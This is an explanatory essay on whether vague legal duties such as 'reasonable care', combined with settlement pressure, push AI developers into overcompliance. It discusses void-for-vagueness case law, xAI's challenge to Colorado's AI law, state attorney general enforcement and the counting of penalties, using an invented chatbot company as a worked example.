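# Vague legal duties and settlement pressure on AI developers

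## The argument in five steps, and the legal terms it uses

Many American laws that apply to AI companies impose a general duty instead of listing required acts. For example, a developer must take "reasonable care" or avoid "unfair or deceptive" practices, and a court decides afterwards whether it did. Often the company settles before a court decides. It pays money and promises to change its conduct, usually without admitting that it broke the law. Critics argue that broad duties and settlements together let officials obtain money and promises from developers who could not have predicted how a court would rule.

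Legislators and enforcers have both relied on such duties. In 2024 Colorado enacted a law requiring developers of AI systems that influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. In September 2026 US senators were negotiating a national "duty of care". Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that the commerce secretary would be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, but Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable. On October 14 eight state attorneys general, the chief law officers of their states, each sued OpenAI, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits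 Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026).

The critics' argument runs as follows.

1. A developer cannot learn from the duty, before it acts, what it must do.
2. Officials choose freely whom to charge and how much to ask for.
3. Contesting a case costs more than settling it, even for a developer with a good defence.
4. So developers settle, and courts seldom say what the duty means.
5. Developers foresee this and give up lawful, useful conduct.

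Most of this argument is older than the current AI industry. Manne (2016), in *Legislative Hearing on 17 FTC Bills*, told a House subcommittee that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, had vague standards and used its investigations to push companies into settling. Manne added that these settlements then served as a body of law that no judge had reviewed. Manne, who headed a free-market institute, drew the testimony from a report written with Berin Szóka, who later made the same case about AI. According to Szóka, Sayyed and Jung (2025), in *DOJ RFI on State Laws Having Significant Adverse Effects*, AI companies need clarity about their obligations so badly that they quickly settle even suits without legal merit, or change how they develop their technology.

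Some of the five steps can hold without the others. Trials are expensive even when the law is clear, so a company may settle a case about a precise requirement because the facts are in dispute. An unclear duty adds another source of uncertainty, because a company can know every fact about its own conduct and still be unable to predict the verdict. Since companies may settle under clear and unclear laws alike, settlements are weak evidence that vagueness caused them. Fear of what a court might eventually decide could also make companies overcautious without any settlements. The steps are most closely linked when cases end before judgment, because the wording then stays unclear for the next developer.

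### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, whose content is fixed before anyone acts, and standards, whose content is decided afterwards, case by case. Suppose a company called Heron sells a chatbot that helps teenagers with their homework, and a parent complains that it gave a fifteen-year-old advice on extreme dieting. If the law requires Heron to report such an incident within 72 hours, that requirement is a rule, and Heron's lawyer can work out the deadline by reading the statute. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents involving the most advanced models, according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026).

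Now suppose that the law also requires "reasonable care to protect minors from foreseeable harm". Heron tested its filter before launch, and it caught 97 of 100 risky questions about dieting. The statute does not specify whether the law required 99, a check on users' ages or a warning to parents. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains that in ordinary negligence cases a court weighs how foreseeable the danger was, how grave the harm could be and how burdensome the missing safeguard would have been. The AI policy group Fathom objects that judges and juries without technical expertise do this weighing, and only after someone has been hurt. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that lawyers have long struggled to build negligence cases against software developers because it is hard to say what the standard of care is.

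A duty is vague, as the term is used here, when a careful reader cannot tell over a wide range of conduct whether a company has met it. A general standard is not necessarily vague. If Heron had released its chatbot without any testing, few lawyers would have doubted the outcome. Whether a duty is vague depends partly on how much settled practice there is to give its words meaning. In a letter about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed, Anthropic (2024) wrote that best practices in AI safety were still the subject of original research. The company's leaders had spent months drafting its own safety policy, and applying it to a first product launch still uncovered many ambiguities. This admission supports the complaint about vagueness, but it also weakens the case for using rules instead, because a legislature is unlikely to write clear instructions for a whole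 industry if a developer cannot write them for itself.

Rules also have drawbacks. In the same letter, Anthropic asked California to replace a 72-hour reporting deadline with a 15-day one. The 72-hour deadline was clear, but Anthropic thought it would distract the people dealing with the incident. In *The Perils of Excessive Discretion*, Cooper calls the choice between rules and standards a well-known trade-off between certainty and flexibility.

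Real statutes mix the two. Colorado's law gave developers ninety days to tell the attorney general about discrimination by their systems. That deadline is a rule, but the ninety days could start with a "credible report". xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which the developer of the Grok chatbot filed against Colorado's attorney general, raises the question, among many others, of whether a single consumer's complaint would be enough. xAI relies partly on fair notice, the constitutional requirement that people be able to learn what the law requires before the state punishes them. Courts do not, however, strike down a law merely because it is hard to apply.

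### What an enforcer can ask for

Heron might first receive a civil investigative demand, an order to hand over documents and answer questions, and would start paying lawyers then. State attorneys general can issue these demands before filing suit, and Benesch's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026) points out that they can do so before clear standards exist.

If the state then sues, the case will probably be civil. The state must show only that its account is more likely true than not, and Heron could lose money and freedom of action. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and usually must also prove a guilty state of mind. A conviction gives the company a criminal record and may send individuals to prison. Prosecutors can also offer a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file charges but drop them later if the company pays and reforms.

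In the civil case, the state can ask for several things together. One is a civil penalty, or fine, which was $20,000 per violation under the Colorado law. If Heron's chatbot gave similar advice in 2,000 conversations, and each counts as a violation, the penalty could reach $40 million. The state can also ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, such as closing the service to anyone under 18. It can seek an injunction before anyone has been harmed, which is why Anthropic (2024), in a second letter after California's legislators had narrowed SB 1047, still called the attorney general's power to seek one "a vector for overreach". The state might also ask for disgorgement, which would require Heron to give up the profit it earned unlawfully, say $3 million from teenagers' subscriptions. Heron's exposure is the total of these, the most it could lose if the court ruled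 against it on every point.

A consent order differs from other orders because Heron agrees to it. Heron might pay $4 million, check users' ages and file yearly safety reports, without admitting any violation. Once a judge or an agency enters the agreement as an order, it binds Heron like any other order, and breaking it is itself an offence. FTC consumer protection orders expire after 20 years if the agency enters them, but never expire if a federal court enters them, according to Kelley Drye's *The FTC's 20-Year Consent Order Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair*.

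Suppose Heron's lawyers put its chance of winning at nine in ten, and a trial would cost $6 million. Heron would spend more on winning than on settling and still run a one-in-ten risk of losing up to $43 million, so it signs. Settlement pressure is the part of its reason for signing that comes from the cost and risk of a trial, not from the likelihood that it broke the law. A rival that reads the order learns what Heron agreed to, but not whether the law required it, and stops offering its own tutoring service to teenagers, although the service was safe and lawful. This is overcompliance, which means giving up more useful activity than the law demands or the avoided harm is worth. These figures are invented to make the argument work. With a trial cost of $1 million, or a lower penalty, Heron might well have fought.

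A developer that sues may not get a ruling on whether a law is too vague either. xAI sued before Colorado's law took effect, and the Justice Department joined the suit on its side. The parties, including the attorney general, then asked the court to suspend the schedule because legislators might replace the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that a magistrate judge protected developers from penalties in the meantime, without first ruling on whether the wording was too vague. Colorado lawmakers then advanced a replacement bill (Jung, 2026).

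### Who can bring a case

Private individuals can sue AI developers without any AI statute. Under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to people their activities foreseeably endanger. Lawfare concludes that frontier developers, the companies training the most capable general models, already face considerable liability. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google for negligence, among other claims, after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot and died by suicide. The judge refused to dismiss the case. Private suits involve the unclear duty and the cost of trial, but they have little to do with officials' freedom to choose defendants, so an argument against vague public enforcement is not automatically an argument against negligence law.

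State attorneys general are the main enforcers in the dispute. Most are elected, and they can use consumer protection statutes, which are broad laws against unfair or deceptive business practices that usually carry a penalty for each violation. They often act together and across party lines. In 2026, a coalition of 51 attorneys general proposed a settlement under which Meta would pay $17 billion over ten years and restrict minors' daily use of its services, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Troutman Pepper Locke's *Compliance in the Wild West* (2026) reports that attorneys general have publicly called enforcement and substantial settlements the most effective way to regulate AI at this early stage. The law firm advises companies facing such cases, so it has some interest in describing the threat as large. If its report is accurate, though, these officials seek settlements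 by choice, and not only because courts are crowded. Other state bodies can also act. Pennsylvania's Department of State, for example, sued Character.AI over chatbots that posed as licensed psychiatrists.

Szóka and colleagues explain that the FTC generally cannot obtain civil penalties for a first violation of its broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices unless the company has broken a specific rule or order. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the agency's power to seek injunctions does not let it recover money for consumers. Szóka and colleagues think the limit on penalties deliberately offsets the ban's vague wording, and they want the same limit on states that bring AI cases. On their account, the part of the argument about money applies mainly to enforcement by states rather than federal agencies.

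Federal or state prosecutors bring criminal cases. An attorney general can sometimes act as a prosecutor, and in April 2026 Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into whether an AI company was responsible for its chatbot's part in a violent incident.

### Who makes the argument, and who rejects it

Developers make this argument about particular laws. In its complaint, xAI says that Colorado gave its attorney general "virtually unfettered discretion" to pursue political opponents. Anthropic warned that SB 1047 would give agencies a "broad yet vague" mandate. But it was willing to let courts judge "reasonable care" after a catastrophe, so it objected to enforcement before harm rather than to standards as such.

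Free-market institutes direct the argument mostly at the FTC and the states, and not all of them want rules to replace standards. The R Street Institute (2018) prefers case-by-case decisions to industry-wide rulemaking in fast-changing fields, as long as courts actually decide the cases. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* accepts applying general consumer protection law to AI and opposes only special liability for using AI.

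The legal scholar Cooper argues that, in competition law, the FTC should bind itself to a narrower reading of "unfair" so that companies can predict what it will challenge.

People who think broad duties are necessary answer that nobody can list in advance the ways a new technology will do harm. In a 1980 policy statement that Manne quotes, the FTC reasoned that a complete list of unfair practices would soon go out of date or leave loopholes. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argues that negligence is a good fit for AI models that can do many different things and keep changing, because it is a general standard.

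Others think that companies get off too lightly. In remarks published by the FTC, Commissioner Thomas Rosch asked whether taxpayers get their money's worth when the government settles competition cases. Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026) describes how 18 attorneys general opposed a bank's proposed class settlement because it gave customers too little. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that the law itself is weak, because a developer that takes the customary precautions will probably escape liability even if it knew they were likely to fail. People in this camp see Heron's $4 million as a tenth of the penalty for endangering teenagers in 2,000 conversations, and the nine-in-ten chance of winning as a reason to strengthen the law.

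## When a legal duty is too vague

American courts have heard complaints about vague laws, like the one that begins the critics' argument, for more than a century. A court can refuse to enforce a law as "void for vagueness" if people have to guess what it forbids. Courts rarely find rules for businesses void on this ground, and they have upheld duties to act reasonably even where a breach is a crime.

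### Vague, broad, ambiguous and strict duties

People who object to AI laws use "vague" for several faults. Suppose a state ordered Heron, the company with the homework chatbot, to block every user under 18. That duty would be broad, since it would stop millions of harmless conversations, but Heron would know what to do. Suppose instead that the statute protected "children" without defining them. The word could mean people under 13, as it does in the federal law on children's online privacy, or people under 18. The duty would then be ambiguous, with two definite readings, until a court chose one. A strict duty would make Heron pay for every injury its chatbot caused, however careful it had been. Heron might find that unfair and struggle to predict how much it would owe, but it would not have to guess how much care the law required.

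A duty of "reasonable care to protect minors" creates doubt that is harder to resolve. If a court ruled that Heron's filter was good enough because it caught 97 of 100 risky questions, a rival whose filter caught 94 would still not know whether its own was good enough. Each ruling settles whether one level of performance is enough, so it can take many rulings to make the duty predictable.

Courts also distinguish breadth from vagueness. In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the opinion reproduced in UMKC School of Law's *Case for Problem 2*, the Supreme Court explained that people can challenge an imprecise law as overbroad, meaning that it forbids a substantial amount of constitutionally protected conduct, or as vague. A Chicago ordinance required police to disperse groups that stood around "with no apparent purpose" if anyone in the group looked like a gang member. The Court struck the ordinance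 down as vague without relying on overbreadth.

### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

Oklahoma once made it a crime for state contractors to pay workers less than the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality". In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that employers in any area paid a range of wages and that nobody could say how far a "locality" extended. It held the law void on fair notice grounds, because people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning".

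The other ground is that a vague law gives too much discretion to the people who enforce it. Jacksonville, Florida, had a vagrancy ordinance that made criminals of "habitual loafers", "common night walkers" and people who wandered about with no lawful purpose. Police used it to arrest two white women and two black men driving together to a nightclub, and charged them with "prowling by auto". In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972) the Supreme Court held that the ordinance failed on both grounds. It gave no warning, since it covered things that ordinary people do, and it let the police arrest almost anyone they found suspicious.

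A few months later, in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court set out both grounds together. It wrote that vague laws may trap innocent people and leave "basic policy matters to policemen, judges, and juries" to settle case by case. But Richard Grayned, who had joined a demonstration outside a high school, lost his vagueness challenge. The Court upheld the city's ban on wilfully making noise that disturbed or tended to disturb a school session. The school setting gave the words enough meaning, because people can tell whether a noise is disrupting lessons.

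In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Court called arbitrary enforcement the more important of the two grounds. This ground overlaps only slightly with the second step of the critics' argument, which concerns officials' freedom to choose. A judge applying the constitutional doctrine asks whether the legislature gave officials a standard to enforce. If it did, the law does not become vague when officials pursue only some of the people who break it.

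Two recent Supreme Court decisions help people who challenge a law as too vague. A federal gun law imposed at least 15 years in prison on people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, including any crime that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each earlier crime, rather than look at what the defendant had done, then estimate how risky it was and decide whether that was risky enough. The Court had interpreted the clause in four earlier cases, but lower courts still disagreed about it. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Court held the clause void for vagueness. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) it struck down a similar clause for the same reason, by five votes to four. The government had wanted to use that clause to deport a permanent resident convicted of two burglaries.

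*Johnson* helps developers because the Court rejected the idea that a law is constitutional merely because some conduct plainly violates it. A company that released a chatbot for teenagers without testing it would obviously fail a duty of reasonable care, but that example alone is no longer enough to uphold the duty. The decision also hurts developers, because Justice Scalia wrote that the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone really did. A court judging Heron would look at Heron's own tests and filter and would not have to imagine a typical chatbot.

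### Why "reasonable" usually survives

In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld a criminal standard that depended on what a jury would find unreasonable. Since 1911 the Court had read the main federal antitrust statute as forbidding only unreasonable restraints of trade. Officers of a turpentine and rosin company, charged under the statute, argued that nobody could know in advance what a jury would find unreasonable. Justice Holmes replied that people's fates often depend on whether they judge a matter of degree the way a jury later will. For example, someone whose dangerous act kills a bystander may be guilty of manslaughter or murder depending on how obvious the jury thinks the danger was. The Court reversed the officers' convictions for other reasons.

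Eight years later, however, the Court struck down a law that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. Prosecutors had used the law against a St. Louis grocer over the price of his sugar. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the justices held that nobody could foresee what a jury would take into account. Jurors might have considered the grocer's costs, his profit, his rivals' prices or what his customers could afford, and Congress had not said which of these mattered.

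Holmes had explained the difference in another case about prices, *International Harvester Co. v. Kentucky* (1914). Kentucky punished companies that combined to push a price above its "real value", meaning its price in a normal and fair market. To comply, companies had to guess what the price would be in a market that did not exist. In areas like negligence, by contrast, Holmes wrote that conditions stay much the same, and that earlier civil cases and familiar practice make it "comparatively easy for common sense to keep to what is safe".

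Holmes's explanation is hard to apply to AI laws. Developers release new models every few months, courts have decided few cases about how much care they owe, and Anthropic told California in 2024 that best practices in AI safety were still a research question. A developer could fairly argue that it has less guidance than a driver about what "reasonable care" requires. But courts applied negligence law to railways and cars while both were new, and precedents and customs developed afterward. So Holmes's reasoning supports the claim that the duty is hard to predict in its early years much more strongly than the claim that courts should strike it down.

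Courts can uphold even a vaguely worded price law if it requires proof of a bad purpose. In *United States v. National Dairy Products Corp.* (1963), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling at "unreasonably low prices" to destroy a competitor, because a company that sells below cost to ruin a rival knows what it is doing. A duty of reasonable care doesn't require a bad purpose, so Heron could breach it through an honest misjudgment.

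### Businesses, civil penalties and changes of policy

Courts apply a less strict vagueness test to laws that regulate business. A village in Illinois required shops to get a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", and set fines of up to $500. A shop that sold records and smoking accessories sued before the village had charged it. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) the Supreme Court upheld the ordinance. The Court reasoned that businesses have to plan carefully, so they can be expected to read the law first, and that they can often ask officials what it means. It also said that a law with civil penalties can be less precise than one with criminal penalties, because civil penalties do less damage. The Court said it would apply a stricter test to a law that threatened free speech.

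These reasons apply only partly to AI developers. Large developers employ lawyers who read statutes, but asking officials for an interpretation helps only if the officials answer and then stick to it.

Justice Gorsuch has questioned whether civil laws should get an easier vagueness test than criminal laws. In *Dimaya*, the government argued that the easier test should apply because deportation is a civil matter. Four justices answered that deportation is severe enough to call for the criminal test. Gorsuch, who supplied the fifth vote, noted that governments now use civil laws to take homes, end careers and impose fines that punish rather than compensate. On this view, it is odd that a shoplifter has a stronger right to clear wording than Heron would have when facing a $40 million civil penalty. No other justice joined Gorsuch's opinion, so developers cannot rely on it as law.

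A company can also lack notice because an agency changes its policy. For years the Federal Communications Commission generally did not punish broadcasters for a single swear word on live television. In 2004 it announced that one could be indecent, and it later applied the new policy to awards shows that Fox had broadcast in 2002 and 2003 and to a brief nude scene that ABC had shown in 2003. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously set aside the agency's decisions because the broadcasters could not have known of the policy when they aired the programmes. The Court did not decide whether the new policy was too vague.

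*Fox* protects companies from agencies that reverse a position. If an attorney general told developers that a yearly safety test was enough, then sued one for not testing monthly over the same period, that developer could invoke *Fox*. If the attorney general had never given any guidance, there would be no reversal, and the developer would have to rely on the wording of the statute.

### Two data-security cases

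When the Federal Trade Commission sued the hotel group Wyndham in 2012, it had issued guidance on data security but no binding rules for most companies. Hackers had broken into Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stolen the payment-card details of more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that the company had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls where needed. It called these practices "unfair". Wyndham replied that no company could tell from that word which precautions to take.

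In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument. A company can demand a high degree of certainty about an agency's interpretation of a statute if the court will defer to it. But Wyndham had insisted that the judges interpret the statute themselves, so it was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant. Congress had defined an unfair practice as one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A company could therefore see that it had to compare the likely harm from weak security with the cost of improving it. The judges accepted that this comparison would be hard in borderline cases, but they did not consider Wyndham's case borderline, especially after the second break-in.

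The court also considered the FTC's 2007 guide for businesses, which recommended many of the precautions that Wyndham allegedly lacked, and the agency's complaints against other companies, which described similar failures. But the judges agreed with Wyndham that consent orders did little to show what the law required, since the companies that sign them admit nothing. That supports part of Manne's complaint that FTC settlements serve as law. Wyndham then settled in December 2015 and accepted a 20-year order, so no court decided whether its security had been unfair.

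The case shows why developers may struggle to win a vagueness argument even when the duty is unclear. Courts usually judge whether a company had fair notice on the facts of its own case, and officials tend to sue after something has visibly gone wrong. A company that has had three break-ins is a poor test case for one with a 97 per cent filter and no earlier complaints.

The FTC's next major test, against LabMD, went differently. LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta. Its billing manager had installed a music-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 people. The FTC's commissioners found LabMD's data security unfair and ordered it to set up a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. LabMD challenged the order in the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court.

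In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018) the judges assumed that careless security could be an unfair practice, but they threw out the FTC's order. They imagined the FTC accusing LabMD of breaking it. The agency would name a missing precaution and call an expert to testify that a reasonable programme needed it. LabMD's expert would disagree. Nothing in the order would help the judge hearing the dispute decide between them, so a ruling for the FTC would in effect add a new term. The agency could then name another missing precaution, and that judge would gradually take over running LabMD's computer security.

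The two decisions are compatible, although one upheld nearly the same standard that the other rejected. Congress writes a statute for thousands of companies whose circumstances it cannot know, while an agency writes an order for one company after investigating it and can list what was missing. Under the statute, the FTC must first prove that a practice was unfair, and it generally cannot obtain a penalty for a first violation. Once an order is in force, each breach can bring penalties or a finding of contempt, so the company needs to know what counts as a breach. Federal court rules therefore require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires.

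In 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote that the agency had made its data-security orders more specific, partly because of the *LabMD* decision. But the decision helps companies that settle much less than it helps those that litigate, because the FTC's procedures require companies to waive judicial review when they agree to a consent order. If Heron agreed to keep a "reasonable" safety programme for 20 years, it would be accepting the kind of term that LabMD defeated in court, and it probably could not appeal.

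### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

xAI's suit against Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, could have tested these principles on an AI law. xAI filed it on April 9, 2026, and vagueness was one of six constitutional claims. An unclear law can leave doubt about whom it covers or about what counts as a violation, a distinction that Chan Robles' *Constitution of the USA* traces to a 1948 Supreme Court decision. xAI alleged both, but its objections are not all about vagueness in the strict sense.

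| Wording in the Colorado law | xAI's objection | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" risks | The law does not define them | A matter of degree, as in *Nash* |
| Discrimination based on a "perceived" trait | Perceived by the person affected or by the AI system? | Ambiguity, which one ruling could end |
| AI use that redresses "historical discrimination" is exempt | How far back does history go, and does it include Irish and Italian immigrants? | Vagueness |
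| AI is a "substantial factor" if a decision relies on "any content" it generates | This takes in virtually every use of AI | Mostly breadth |
| "High-level" summaries of training data | How high-level? | A matter of degree, which the attorney general could settle by rule |

xAI said little against "reasonable care" except that the statute did not define it, which would probably not be enough under *Nash* and *Hoffman Estates*. The statute also presumed that a developer had used reasonable care if it complied with the disclosure requirements and any rules the attorney general issued, although the state could try to rebut that presumption. The exemption for redressing historical discrimination was more open to a vagueness challenge, because neither negligence law nor ordinary business practice gives that phrase a settled limit.

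xAI had two ways to make its claim stronger. One was to present the law as a restriction on speech. Courts examine vague laws more strictly when they might deter protected speech, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia explains, and xAI argued that Grok's answers reflect its editorial choices. A judge who accepted this would expect more precise wording than one who saw the law as regulating tools for hiring and lending. So the vagueness claim may depend on a separate and unsettled question about whether the output of an AI model is its developer's speech.

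xAI also argued that the law invited arbitrary enforcement because Colorado had given one official the power both to write rules under it and to enforce it. That power could also help the state's case, since the official can use rules to clarify broad words before any company faces a penalty.

The Justice Department (2026) supported xAI with a different argument. It alleged that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended racial and other disparities while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) describes two counts, both about equal protection rather than vagueness. The department argued that companies could be liable on statistics alone and would therefore have to adjust their models by race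 and sex. That argument is in some tension with the claim that developers cannot tell what the law requires, though a plaintiff may plead inconsistent arguments in the alternative. Both could be true if developers respond to an unclear duty by choosing whatever looks safest, but that is a claim about behaviour and needs its own evidence.

No court has ruled on vagueness or on any of the other constitutional claims, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, updated on November 16. The magistrate judge who approved the parties' pause on April 27 gave practical reasons, such as saving the cost of litigation. Under the order, which the Clearinghouse reproduces, Weiser may not open an investigation or bring a case over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block while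 the case continues. Because this protection depends on when a violation occurs, conduct during the pause appears to be safe even if enforcement begins later. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

Colorado's legislators replaced the state's AI anti-discrimination law before the judges acted. They passed the new law, SB 26-189, by 57 votes to 6 and 34 to 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026). SB 26-189 has no duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system has helped make an important decision about them. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

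Much of the new law consists of rules in the sense used here, such as the requirement that companies give people further information within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. But some of its wording is general. Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) explains that the law applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the system's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. Companies must also offer human review where that is "commercially reasonable". The state adopted detailed rules on November 19. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists the factors they give for judging what is commercially reasonable: potential harm to the consumer, the cost of review, technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses a review must support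 its decision with specific evidence. Companies can therefore work out what to consider and what records to keep, but not how much cost justifies a refusal.

The attorney general's office also offered companies a reassurance they could not rely on, writing that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind later enforcement decisions and does not define either adjective. The Chamber asked the state to put the policy into the rules and to give companies notice and a chance to correct violations. Crenshaw's point about promises of restraint is sound, whatever the merits of the Chamber's other requests.

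xAI can still revive the case. The April order gives it 28 days from the "final adoption" of the rules to ask for an injunction and, if necessary, to amend its complaint. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) counts the 28 days from adoption, which would make the deadline December 17, but also notes that the rules become final only 20 days after publication. If the period runs from then, xAI has longer. This is ambiguity of the curable kind, since a judge could remove the doubt by naming a date. An amended complaint could not simply repeat the attack on "reasonable care", because the duty has gone.

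The nearest thing to a ruling comes from California, where xAI challenged a law requiring developers to publish information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge found the record too undeveloped to show that xAI was likely to win on vagueness, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The judge was deciding only whether to block the law temporarily and left the vagueness question open. A panel of appeals judges also seemed doubtful about xAI's challenge at a hearing on November 18, according to Atkins' *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). But the judges' reported questions drew on cases about other disclosure laws and offer little evidence about reasonable care.

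### Constitutional but hard to predict

For more than a century, courts have rejected the argument that a duty of reasonable care is unconstitutional because it is general. The duty also gives developers some information. Heron would know that it had to test its chatbot, respond to reports of harm and weigh the danger against the cost of better safeguards.

The critics' argument is stronger for developers that have taken some precautions and cannot tell whether they have taken enough. Suppose Heron asked three experienced lawyers whether its 97 per cent filter met the standard, and they put its chance of losing at 20, 50 and 70 per cent. Heron could not plan sensibly on that advice. A court could still uphold the statute, because a jury can apply a recognised standard to what Heron did, and the lawyers would disagree only about the result.

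Judges also have a reason to set a high constitutional bar for striking down a duty, even one that is hard to predict. Striking down the whole duty would release the company that tested nothing along with Heron. A failed vagueness challenge is therefore poor evidence that developers know what to do. It shows that the duty has enough meaning to remain law, but lawyers may still disagree widely about how a court would apply it to a careful developer.

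## The freedom to choose whom to charge and with what

When a court upholds a broad duty, officials still decide how to use it. An attorney general worried about homework chatbots chooses whether to investigate Heron or a rival, which law to invoke, how many violations to allege, and what settlement terms to accept. A judge would check the choice of law and the number of violations if the case reached judgment. Judges seldom examine why an official picked one company or what the official asked for in private.

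Enforcers often have a wide choice of law because one statute can cover very different conduct. In February 2026 the Texas attorney general sued the shopping platform Temu for allegedly harvesting personal data. He also sued the fashion retailer Shein, partly over toxic chemicals in clothes and toys. Both suits relied on the state's deceptive practices law, according to Orrick's *State Attorneys General Update* (2026). But a poor choice can end a case. Also in February 2026, a federal court dismissed Missouri's suit against Starbucks over its diversity programmes because the state had no standing to bring the federal discrimination claims.

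### Counting violations

In the Temu suit, Texas asked for up to $10,000 per violation. The total depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose Heron sells two products, an app and a browser extension, and both gave risky dieting advice. The advice reached 500 teenagers in 2,000 conversations, and the chatbot sent ten messages in each.

| Unit of counting | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
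| Company | 1 | $10,000 |
| Product | 2 | $20,000 |
| User | 500 | $5 million |
| Conversation | 2,000 | $20 million |
| Message | 20,000 | $200 million |

Heron's conduct is the same in every row, but the last penalty is 20,000 times the first. These are maximums, and a judge could award much less. Courts have also settled what counts as one violation under some statutes. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), which concerned encyclopedia sellers, California's Supreme Court counted the people who heard the false statements, not the statements. If a court counted Heron's violations the same way, the company could owe up to $5 million. But a company can find out how a court will count only by litigating, and until the court rules, the official can negotiate from the highest count the statute plausibly allows.

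### Threats and unequal treatment

Kentucky charged Paul Hayes with passing a forged instrument for $88.30, an offence that carried two to ten years in prison. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years if Hayes pleaded guilty, and threatened to seek a second charge under the state's habitual criminal law if he refused. That law required a life sentence because Hayes had two earlier felony convictions. Hayes refused, and the prosecutor carried out the threat. A jury convicted Hayes, and he received a life sentence.

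In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Hayes's sentence by five votes to four. The majority agreed that a state may not punish people for using their legal rights, but it saw no punishment in plea bargaining as long as the accused could accept or reject the offer. It added that Hayes would have been in the same position if the prosecutor had brought the heavier charge at the start and then offered to drop it. Justice Blackmun replied in dissent that the prosecutor had admitted bringing the heavier charge only to discourage Hayes from going to trial. *The Hidden Law of Plea Bargaining* concludes that constitutional law places almost no limits on prosecutors in plea negotiations.

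If an attorney general told Heron to settle by Friday or have its violations counted message by message, the threat would be milder than the one Hayes faced, because only money would be at stake. Heron could hardly expect more constitutional protection than Hayes got. However, nobody disputed that Hayes had two earlier convictions, and the Court limited its holding to charges on which a defendant was "plainly subject to prosecution". Under a duty of reasonable care, Heron may not know whether it has committed even one violation. So the decision more plainly permits hard bargaining over a clear offence than over a doubtful one. This distinction may not help Heron much in practice, because a prosecutor needs only probable cause to bring a charge, and a civil enforcer needs little more than a plausible complaint.

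Legislatures can reduce this leverage by changing the penalty. By the time the Court ruled, Kentucky had replaced its habitual criminal law with one under which Hayes would have faced 10 to 20 years at most.

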